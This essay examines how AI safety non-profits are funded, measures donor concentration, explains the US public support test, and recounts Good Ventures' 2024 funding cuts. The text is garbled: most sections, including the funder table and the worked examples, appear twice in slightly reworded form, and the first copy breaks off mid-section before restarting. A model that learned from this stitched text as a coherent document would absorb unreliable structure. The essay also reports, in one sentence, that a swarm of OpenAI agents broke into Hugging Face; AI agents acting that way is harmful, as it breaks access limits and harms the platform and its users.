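# Small donors and large philanthropists as funders of AI safety organisations

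## Who pays for AI safety work and how to measure dependence on a donor

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. AI companies, universities and government institutes do some of this work, and independent organisations, most of them non-profits, do much of the rest. Redwood Research studies how a developer could stay in control of an AI system that was trying to subvert its safeguards. Epoch AI publishes data on the computing power and abilities of AI models, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and several think tanks draft policy for governments. These organisations depend mainly on donations, and for years one couple's foundation supplied more than half of the philanthropic money in the field. People who run or give to these organisations have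 a practical interest in how relying on one large donor affects them, compared with relying on many small ones.

AI safety organisations have little to sell. Epoch's data help governments, journalists and researchers, who mostly pay nothing for them. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, acknowledges that companies often have little commercial reason to produce such data. The customers with the most money are the AI companies, whose conduct these organisations are supposed to judge. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).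 If Redwood had depended on OpenAI's fees, its findings would have been easier to dismiss. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name another funder. Even the government institutes, he said, have struggled to keep their staff.

Some funders go further and refuse money from AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers last updated on 1 November. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it gives away its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, to keep its policy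 grants free of any financial interest in those companies. The practice is far from universal. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, named the AI Safety Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, backs that fund.

### The main funders and their shares

Most of the large donors came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible, and that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously well before most philanthropists did. The largest is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises it. AI is only one of about a dozen causes Coefficient supports. In July 2026, Coefficient and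 Good Ventures raised a single commitment to global health from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), started in 2019, asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Two more funders started giving in this field in 2026. Lightcone Commons runs grant rounds for several funders together, and the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

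Manifund, itself a small grantmaker, made the most recent attempt to add all this up. Its compilers describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Origin of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess from a promise of more than $130M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
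| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Published results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Various |
| Sum of the rows | $566M | $1,852M | |

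On these figures, Coefficient accounted for 72% of the money in 2025 and would account for 54% in 2026. The 2026 share depends on plans that may not be carried out. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. If it gives only the $130 million it has mentioned, and Astralis raises no more than the $60 million it had raised by August, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 59%.

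The 2025 column also has problems. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across all global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024 and on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Since $351 million is more than the AI fund's whole public list, the list must be incomplete. The SFF row, by contrast, overstates AI funding because Manifund counts all of the fund's money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the fund's 89 recommended organisations by their websites, put about 86% of the money under AI.

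Commitments also often cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch over three, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. A good part of the $1.8 billion committed to the field in 2026 will therefore be spent in later years. Manifund also warns that the figures count some money twice, such as when Coefficient funds an organisation that makes its own grants. The figures exclude gifts that individuals make directly to organisations, so they don't show how much small donors contribute.

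A rougher estimate comes from Coefficient, which wrote in 2025 that philanthropy against climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Manifund's estimate of $566 million for 2025, because Coefficient and Longview both say they at least doubled their AI giving between 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that the two estimates use different definitions of "AI safety". Manifund also has a database called Trace, but it will not resolve the discrepancy, because Manifund says that AI assigned most of its cause labels and that its totals for funders who do not report are guesses.

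Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Assuming the mix of donors was the same for AI safety, Good Ventures supplied roughly 58% of the field's money that year. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written around the end of 2024 after he had served as an SFF recommender, also estimates that more than half came from Good Ventures. For 2026, the same assumption gives about 45%, including Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons. Because the inputs are uncertain, "roughly half" is a safer estimate.

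The share may well keep falling, since Anthropic's founders and employees are expected to give away large sums. But the growth so far has come mostly from established funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted in its July edition that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

### Two measures of concentration

Field-wide shares are a poor guide to any single organisation's dependence on Coefficient, which may provide all of its money or none. The simplest measure of funding concentration is the largest-donor share, the fraction of an organisation's income that comes from its biggest donor and would be lost if that donor left. Todd wrote that Good Ventures often provided 80% of its grantees' funding.

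The largest-donor share ignores everyone else. A second measure, the effective number of donors, takes them all into account. Write each donor's share of income as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up, and divide one by the sum:

effective number of donors = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If ten donors each give a tenth of the funding, the squares of their shares sum to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the effective number of donors is 10. An organisation of the kind Todd described might get 80% of its funding from one donor and 0.1% from each of 200 others. The large donor adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the sum, and the other 200 together add 200 × 0.001² = 0.0002. The organisation has 201 donors, but the effective number is 1/0.6402, or about 1.6.

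If a single donor replaced those 200 people and gave the whole 20%, the effective number would be 1/0.68, or about 1.5. So when one donor dominates, the effective number depends little on whether the remaining money comes from one donor or hundreds. The difference is clearer when the largest share is lower. If the biggest donor gives 40% and two others give 30% each, the effective number is 2.9; if 600 people give 0.1% each instead, it is 6.2. The largest-donor share is 40% in both cases, but losing any other donor would seriously harm the first organisation and go unnoticed in the second.

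The formula gives 1.8 for 2025 and about 3.0 for 2026 when applied to the grantmakers in Manifund's table. In 2025, funding for the field as a whole was about as concentrated as that of an organisation that gets 73% of its money from one donor and the rest from many small donors.

Both measures depend on whom one counts as a donor. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. Tallinn is to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, which gives the round an effective number of donors just under 2. This diversifies SFF's funding but can make a grantee more dependent on Moskovitz. An organisation might get half its income from Good Ventures through Coefficient and have gone to SFF for the other half to balance it. If its SFF grant splits in the same proportion as the round, about 73% of its income now comes from Moskovitz and his wife. FAR.AI has a milder version of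 this problem, since its list of supporters includes both Coefficient and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that Coefficient has supported.

How long an organisation would last after losing a donor depends on its runway, the time it can operate on money it already has, which neither measure includes. An organisation that spends $10 million a year, holds $10 million in reserve and loses the donor who provides 80% of its income still receives $2 million a year. It therefore draws $8 million a year from its reserve and has fifteen months to find a replacement or shrink. If it held only $2 million in reserve, it would have three months.

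### The US public support test

Relying on a few large donors also has legal consequences for American charities. The US Internal Revenue Service treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, which a charity funded by donations usually does by showing broad public support. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and face taxes on lobbying that in practice prevent most of it. Their donors get less generous tax deductions, and other foundations must supervise grants to them more closely. A policy organisation that lost public charity status might have to drop part of its work.

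Under the main test, at least a third of the charity's total support over five years (the current tax year and the four before it) must come from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support for the period, though their full amount counts toward the total. A donor shares this 2% limit with close relatives and any companies the donor controls.

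For example, a charity might receive $10 million over the five years, with $8 million from one donor and $5,000 from each of 400 others. The cap is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, so only $200,000 of the large donor's money counts as public support. The other 400 donors are all below the cap, so their full $2 million counts. Public support is $2.2 million, or 22%, and the charity fails the test.

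A charity with at least 10% public support can still keep its status if the facts and circumstances favour it. It must show that it continually seeks new public or government support, and the authority also weighs factors such as whether its board represents the public and how widely its support is spread. At 22%, this charity could pass, but it would have to make a case, whereas a charity above one third qualifies on the calculation alone.

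Two further rules can change the result entirely. The first excludes unusual grants from both sides of the calculation. These are large, unexpected gifts from people with no prior influence over the charity, who were attracted by the public nature of its work. If the $8 million were such a gift, total support would fall to $2 million, all of it public. A grant that a foundation renews every two years would be hard to describe as unexpected. The second rule exempts gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities from the 2% cap. These gifts count in full, unless the original donor earmarked the money for the recipient, in which case it counts as a gift from that donor.

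The threshold allows a charity to depend heavily on a single donor. If everyone else's gifts fall under the cap, one private donor can supply up to about 68.7% of support, because the other 31.3% plus the 2% allowance makes the required third. A charity whose whole income came from one large public charity would pass with 100%, though its effective number of donors would be 1. New charities have public charity status for their first five years on the expectation that they will pass later, and an established charity loses it only after failing two years in a row. A charity can therefore meet the legal definition of public support even if it could not survive losing its main donor.

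### Independence, priorities and accountability

Funding concentration matters because it affects behaviour. Three of these effects are worth separating, since the same donor can improve one and damage another.

Independence is the ability to publish, criticise or refuse things against a funder's wishes without risking the organisation's survival. An organisation that gets 80% of its income from one donor can do this only if the donor tolerates it. Its director can see that risk in the budget, even if the donor never makes a threat. Funders do sometimes act on what grantees say. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called contrary to its values, though he had already received an earlier grant. Whether or not SFF was right, the decision was its to make. Donors also leave for reasons unrelated to any one grantee,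 as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding several kinds of work.

However, a large donor who pays years in advance can make an organisation independent of everyone else. With two years of expected funding, Redwood can risk annoying OpenAI. Having many small donors offers a different protection, because none of them can punish the organisation alone. But they read the same news and may share an employer or a political camp. If two hundred of them stop giving in the same month, the damage is the same as losing one large donor, and this risk doesn't appear in either measure of concentration.

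By priorities I mean what an organisation works on and who, in practice, chooses it.

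## Who pays for AI safety work and how to measure dependence on a donor

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. Companies that build AI systems do some of this work, as do universities and government institutes. Independent organisations, most of them non-profits, do much of the rest. Redwood Research studies how a developer could stay in control of an AI system that was trying to subvert its safeguards. Epoch AI publishes data on the computing power and abilities of AI models, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and a range of think tanks draft policy for governments. These organisations depend mainly on donations, and for years one couple's foundation supplied more than half of the philanthropic money in the field. People who run or give to these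 organisations have a practical interest in how relying on one large donor affects an organisation, compared with relying on many small ones.

AI safety organisations have little to sell. Epoch's data help governments, journalists and researchers, but *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, noted that there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data. The customers with the most money are the AI companies, whose conduct many of these organisations set out to judge. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy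 boom* (2026). If Redwood had depended on OpenAI's fees, its findings would have been easier to dismiss. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name another funder, since by his account the government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

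Some funders refuse money from AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund with arms in Britain and Sweden, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, nor from governments or political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers current to 1 November. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it gives away its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest in those companies. Other organisations accept industry-backed money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit, named among its main supporters the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

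### The main funders and their shares

Much of the early money for AI safety came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. The movement took the dangers of advanced AI seriously well before most philanthropists did. The largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is advised by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. AI is only one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. In July 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures raised a single commitment to global health from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

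The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also gives to animal welfare, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Newcomers in 2026 include Lightcone Commons, which runs joint grant rounds for several funders, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

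Manifund, itself a small grantmaker, made the most recent attempt to put figures on AI safety funding. Its compilers describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Origin of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess from a promise of more than $130M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
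| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Published results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Various |
| Sum of the rows | $566M | $1,852M | |

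On these figures, Coefficient provided 72% of the money in 2025 and would provide 54% in 2026. The 2026 figure depends on plans that may not be carried out. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. If it gives only the $130 million it has mentioned, and Astralis raises no more than the $60 million it had by August, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 59%.

The 2025 column also has problems. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the grantmaker's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024 and on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Since $351 million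 is more than the total of the AI fund's public list, that list probably omits some grants. The SFF row is too high because it includes all of the fund's money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the fund's 89 recommended organisations by their websites, put about 86% of the money under AI.

Money committed in one year can also be spent over several. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch over three, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Much of the $1.8 billion committed to the field in 2026 will therefore be spent in later years. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient funds an organisation that makes its own grants. Gifts that individuals make directly to organisations are not counted, so these figures can't be used to work out how much small donors contribute.

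A rougher estimate comes from Coefficient Giving, which wrote in 2025 that philanthropy against climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with $566 million for 2025, since Coefficient and Longview both report more than doubling their giving between those years. The two estimates may define "AI safety" differently. The Trace database, from the same compilers as the table, cannot resolve the discrepancy because, according to Manifund, AI assigned most of its cause labels and its totals for funders who do not report are guesses.

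Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI safety funding had the same mix of donors as Coefficient's giving overall, which is an assumption, Good Ventures supplied roughly 58% of the field's money that year. This agrees with Todd's estimate of more than half in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, apparently written in late 2024 after he had served as an SFF recommender. For 2026, the same assumption gives about 45% when Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons are added back. Because the inputs are uncertain, "roughly half" is a safer estimate.

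The share may keep falling as people with Anthropic stock begin to give, but the growth so far has come mostly from established funders. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

### Two measures of concentration

An organisation may get all of its money from Coefficient or none, so field-wide shares are a poor guide to any single organisation. The simplest measure of funding concentration is the largest-donor share, which is the fraction of an organisation's income that comes from its biggest donor. It shows how much income would be lost if that donor left. Todd wrote that grantees of Good Ventures often received 80% of their funding from that donor.

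The largest-donor share ignores everyone else. A second measure, the effective number of donors, takes them all into account. Write each donor's share of income as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up, and divide one by the sum:

effective number of donors = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If ten donors each give a tenth of the funding, the squares of their shares sum to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the effective number is 10, the same as the actual number. In an organisation of the kind Todd had in mind, one donor might give 80% and 200 people 0.1% each. The large donor adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the sum, and the 200 people together add 200 × 0.001² = 0.0002. The effective number is 1/0.6402, or about 1.6, so although the organisation has 201 donors, its funding is more concentrated than if two donors each gave half.

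If a single second donor replaced those 200 people and gave the full 20%, the effective number would be 1/0.68, or about 1.5. When one donor dominates, then, the effective number changes little whether the rest of the money comes from one donor or many. It is more informative when the largest share is lower. If the biggest donor gives 40% and two others give 30% each, the effective number is 2.9; if the other 60% comes from 600 people giving 0.1% each, it is 6.2. The largest-donor share is 40% in both cases, but only the first organisation also depends heavily on two other donors.

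Applied to the grantmakers in the table, the formula gives 1.8 for 2025 and about 3.0 for 2026.

Both measures depend on whom one counts as a donor, which is easy to get wrong. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. Tallinn is to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, which gives the round an effective number of almost exactly 2. This diversifies SFF's funding but can concentrate that of its grantees. An organisation that gets half its income from Good Ventures and the other half from SFF would now get about 73% from Moskovitz and his wife, if its SFF grant splits in the same proportion as the round. FAR.AI's list of supporters has a milder version of the problem, since it includes both Coefficient and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that Coefficient has supported.

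Neither measure shows an organisation's runway, which is how long it could keep operating on its reserves and remaining income after losing a donor. If an organisation with a $10 million annual budget loses a donor that provides 80% of it, it must draw $8 million a year from its reserves to maintain its spending. It would have fifteen months to find a replacement or shrink if it held $10 million in reserve, but only three months if it held $2 million.

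### The US public support test

Concentrated funding also has legal consequences for American charities. The Internal Revenue Service treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, which a charity funded by donations usually does by showing broad public support. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and face taxes on lobbying that in practice rule most of it out. Their donors get less generous tax deductions, and other foundations must supervise grants to them more closely. An organisation that works on policy could have to drop part of its work if it lost public charity status.

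Under the main test, at least a third of the charity's total support over five years (the current tax year and the four before it) must come from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support for the period, though their full amount is included in the total. A donor shares this 2% limit with close relatives and any companies the donor controls.

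For example, a charity might receive $10 million in support over the five years, with $8 million from one donor and $5,000 from each of 400 other people. The cap is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, so only $200,000 of the large donor's gift counts as public support. The 400 smaller gifts are below the cap and count in full, adding $2 million. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22% of the total, and the charity fails the test.

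The charity may still keep its status under a fallback test, which requires at least 10% public support and favourable facts and circumstances. It must show that it continually seeks new public or government support, and the tax authority also weighs factors such as whether its board represents the public and how widely its support is spread. With 22% public support, this charity could pass, but it would have to make a case, whereas a charity with more than a third qualifies on the percentage alone.

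Two further rules can change the result. The first excludes unusual grants from both public support and total support. These are large, unexpected gifts from disinterested donors attracted by the charity's public character. If the $8 million were such a gift, total support would fall to $2 million, all of it public. A charity would have trouble calling a grant unexpected, though, if the same foundation renews it every two years. Under the second rule, a funder's legal form can matter more than the size of its gift, because the 2% cap does not apply to gifts from government bodies or other publicly supported charities. These gifts count in full unless the original donor earmarked the money for the recipient, in which case it counts as that donor's.

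Meeting the threshold is poor evidence that a charity could survive losing its main donor. If everyone else's gifts fall under the cap, one private donor can supply up to about 68.7% of support and the charity still passes, because the other 31.3% plus the 2% that counts from the main donor makes a third. A charity whose whole income came from one large public charity would pass with 100%, though its effective number of donors would be 1. A new charity has the status for its first five years if it is expected to pass later, and an established one loses it only after failing two years running.

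### Independence, priorities and accountability

Concentrated funding matters because it affects how an organisation behaves. It helps to consider three aspects of that behaviour separately, because the same donor can improve one and damage another.

Independence is the ability to publish, criticise or refuse something a funder dislikes without risking the organisation's survival. An organisation that gets 80% of its income from one donor has that ability only as long as the donor tolerates it. The donor doesn't need to make threats, because the director can see the risk from the budget. Funders do sometimes act on what grantees say. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth over public statements that it called contrary to its values, though he had already received an earlier grant. SFF had this power whether or not its decision was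 right. Donors also leave for reasons that have little to do with any one grantee's work, as Good Ventures did when it stopped making several kinds of grant.

A large donor who commits money years ahead can, however, make an organisation independent of everyone else. Redwood expects to have funding for two years, so it can risk annoying OpenAI. Having many small donors protects an organisation in a different way, because no single donor can punish it. But small donors read the same news and may share an employer or a political camp, so they may all stop giving at once. If two hundred of them stop in the same month, the organisation is hurt as much as if it had lost one large donor, and neither measure of concentration would have shown that risk beforehand.

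The question in each case is who really chooses the organisation's work. When one donor provides most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admitted that it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and said it was glad AISTOF had been funding some in the meantime. Its technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Many small donors could hardly have organised such a quick correction. In the 2025 letter, Berger warned his own staff against the subtler mistake of thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Yet Coefficient also encourages grantees to bring it bigger plans, and an organisation that triples its budget at one donor's suggestion will find that donor harder to replace.

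Small donors can fill some of the gaps that large funders leave. Todd thought they could act as "angel donors", finding new organisations with budgets under $250,000 that a large, overstretched grantmaker would miss. One worry is that most people give to organisations they have already heard of. An organisation that needs thousands of small donors may drift towards work that makes good publicity, and its appeals take up staff time.

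Accountability depends on who can demand an explanation from the organisation and what they can do if the answer is poor. A single large donor looks strongest on this measure. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, who can ask for budgets and results and can decline to renew. But they may not look closely. To move faster, Coefficient Giving has cut its approvals so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, and it approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. A small donor has almost no reason to investigate, since checking would soon cost more than the gift, and can do nothing about a poor answer except stop giving. Many small donors together, though, can force an organisation to explain itself in public, where critics and rivals will also read the explanation.

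Small donors do not get professional advice. Coefficient looks for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's advisory service starts at $1 million. Someone with $5,000 can browse the public proposals on Manifund's site, give to a fund and trust its managers, or rely on what an organisation publishes about itself.

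## How grantees fared when Good Ventures cut back and FTX collapsed

A large donor can choose to stop giving, usually with some notice, or can run out of money overnight. AI safety organisations have experienced both. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did a fund it had backed, which had said it might give away as much as $1 billion in its first year. Nineteen months later Good Ventures, which had plenty of money and was still increasing its grants overall, decided to stop funding some kinds of work. The Good Ventures cuts were smaller, but they are the better guide to concentrated funding in ordinary times, because they happened only because one couple changed its mind.

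### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop taking on new causes for the time being. It had already notified the grantees who would lose funding. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

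Good Ventures said it cut back because its leaders' attention was limited. It wants to give at a rate that will eventually use up its money, and it had added causes quickly to reach that rate. Each new cause took time and energy from its leaders, which had "stretched us too thin". They now wanted fewer strategies, and ones they felt more committed to. The foundation said that it had made the decision itself, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

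The announcement gave no dollar figure. Tax filings published by ProPublica show that Good Ventures made charitable disbursements of $377.4 million in one recent year. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the cuts, put its grants at about $600 million a year in an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. Five per cent of those sums gives a rough ceiling of $19 million or $30 million, and part of the loss fell on animal welfare. Good Ventures could cut that much without closing any programme. SFF, one of the few alternatives for AI safety groups, allocated about $19 million in its 2024 round, according to Todd.

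Good Ventures didn't name the sub-causes in its announcement, so the people affected publicly pieced the list together. The table shows their reports alongside an October 2025 update from Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

| Area | Who reported that Good Ventures would not fund it | Berger's update, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, Todd | Open to recommendations |
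| Republican-leaning policy groups | Todd; Muehlhauser in part | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Rationality community | Todd, Habryka | Not mentioned |
| High school outreach | Todd | Not mentioned |
| Invertebrates and wild animals | Commenters who work on animal welfare | Not mentioned |

"Digital minds" refers to the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to start funding research on it, so Good Ventures was refusing a new cause rather than dropping an existing one. The rationality community is a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately, centred on the website LessWrong, and its members were among the first to worry about advanced AI. Berger also listed some research on humanity's long-term prospects among the areas that Good Ventures would now consider. He played down the changes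 because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could often find someone else to pay.

Muehlhauser and Habryka disagreed about the funding of "Republican-leaning" work. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that the boundaries were fuzzy and critics exaggerated them. His team regularly sent such proposals to other donors. He thought that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work and that the shortage was of good proposals. Habryka replied that the same funders' earlier choices had put off people who could do the work, and that Muehlhauser would never meet those people.

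Todd guessed that the groups that lost access could still reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He also estimated that their funding bar in the SFF round, meaning the value for money a project had to promise to get funded, was 1.5 to 3 times as high as for groups that could also apply to Good Ventures. SFF stretched its planned budget of $5 million to $15 million and still published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had allocated another $5 million or $10 million.

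Some grantees replaced part of the lost funding. Good Ventures had funded much of the recent work of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, including its publications on shrimps and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit led by Habryka that runs LessWrong, turned to individual donors.

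One participant in the debate thought that Good Ventures owed such groups a slow exit, and compared the cuts with a mass layoff. A worker who loses a job alone can take time to find another, but when a whole factory closes, all its workers are looking at once. Similarly, when a dominant funder leaves an area, its former grantees all approach the same few donors in the same months. The fifteen months of runway in the earlier example might be enough for one organisation seeking new funding, but far too little if ten are seeking it at once.

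### The dispute over reputation and attention

Berger shared the news on an effective altruism forum, where he apologised for the surprise and admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk". More than 140 comments followed, many of them from Moskovitz. He has since deleted his account, so the forum shows his comments as anonymous.

Habryka's main charge is that worry about reputation drove the cuts. He made the case at greatest length in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a 2025 podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted. In his account, Moskovitz became more concerned about his public image around mid-2023 or early 2024, which narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said projects then had to be obviously safe for that image, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka's organisation had lost its funding,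 and the hosts themselves called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one, which the hosts read out.

In the forum thread, Habryka described the new policy as a blacklist. He argued that if Good Ventures had simply wanted to concentrate on its priorities, which included AI safety, an organisation that worked on AI safety should have remained eligible. Lightcone worked on AI safety but was excluded, so he inferred that Good Ventures was ruling out certain methods, associations and conclusions.

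Moskovitz accepted part of this. He first endorsed a comment of Habryka's that mentioned both reputation and the burdens of "weird" projects, then withdrew the endorsement because readers had taken it to be about public relations alone. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence all constrained him more than money did. For example, he was anxious about retribution for his political giving, but was willing to endure that because he believed in the work. By contrast, he had to give attention to insect welfare even though, after thinking about it for a long time, he still doubted that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs.

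He had also tried to solve the problem grant by grant, but he couldn't tell when a proposal arrived whether he would later regret funding it, so he cut whole categories. He said he would rather forgo some good than stay responsible for a community whose choices he often disliked, even if funding it did more good than harm.

Some evidence suggests that reputation was not the only reason for the cuts. One commenter pointed out that most of the hostile press about effective altruism in the previous year concerned work that Good Ventures kept funding. But Moskovitz never denied that reputation was a factor, and the two men agree that the projects were not dropped because someone had compared them with others and found them less effective, so the grantees could not have kept their funding by doing better work.

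The cuts also affected organisations that lost no funding, because a grantee that did lose funding could perhaps have kept it by being more careful about whom it associated with. Neither Habryka nor Moskovitz had measured this effect, but Habryka reported that people in and around Open Philanthropy had become more cautious. Moskovitz replied that he trusted this description over his own impressions, and that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he had not intended and would try to reduce.

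Habryka also guessed that an organisation could lose a grant by publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures. In the later exchange Muehlhauser posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies. The list mistakenly included journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had not funded. Even without that error, it would not have tested Habryka's guess, which was about criticism of the funder, not of AI companies.

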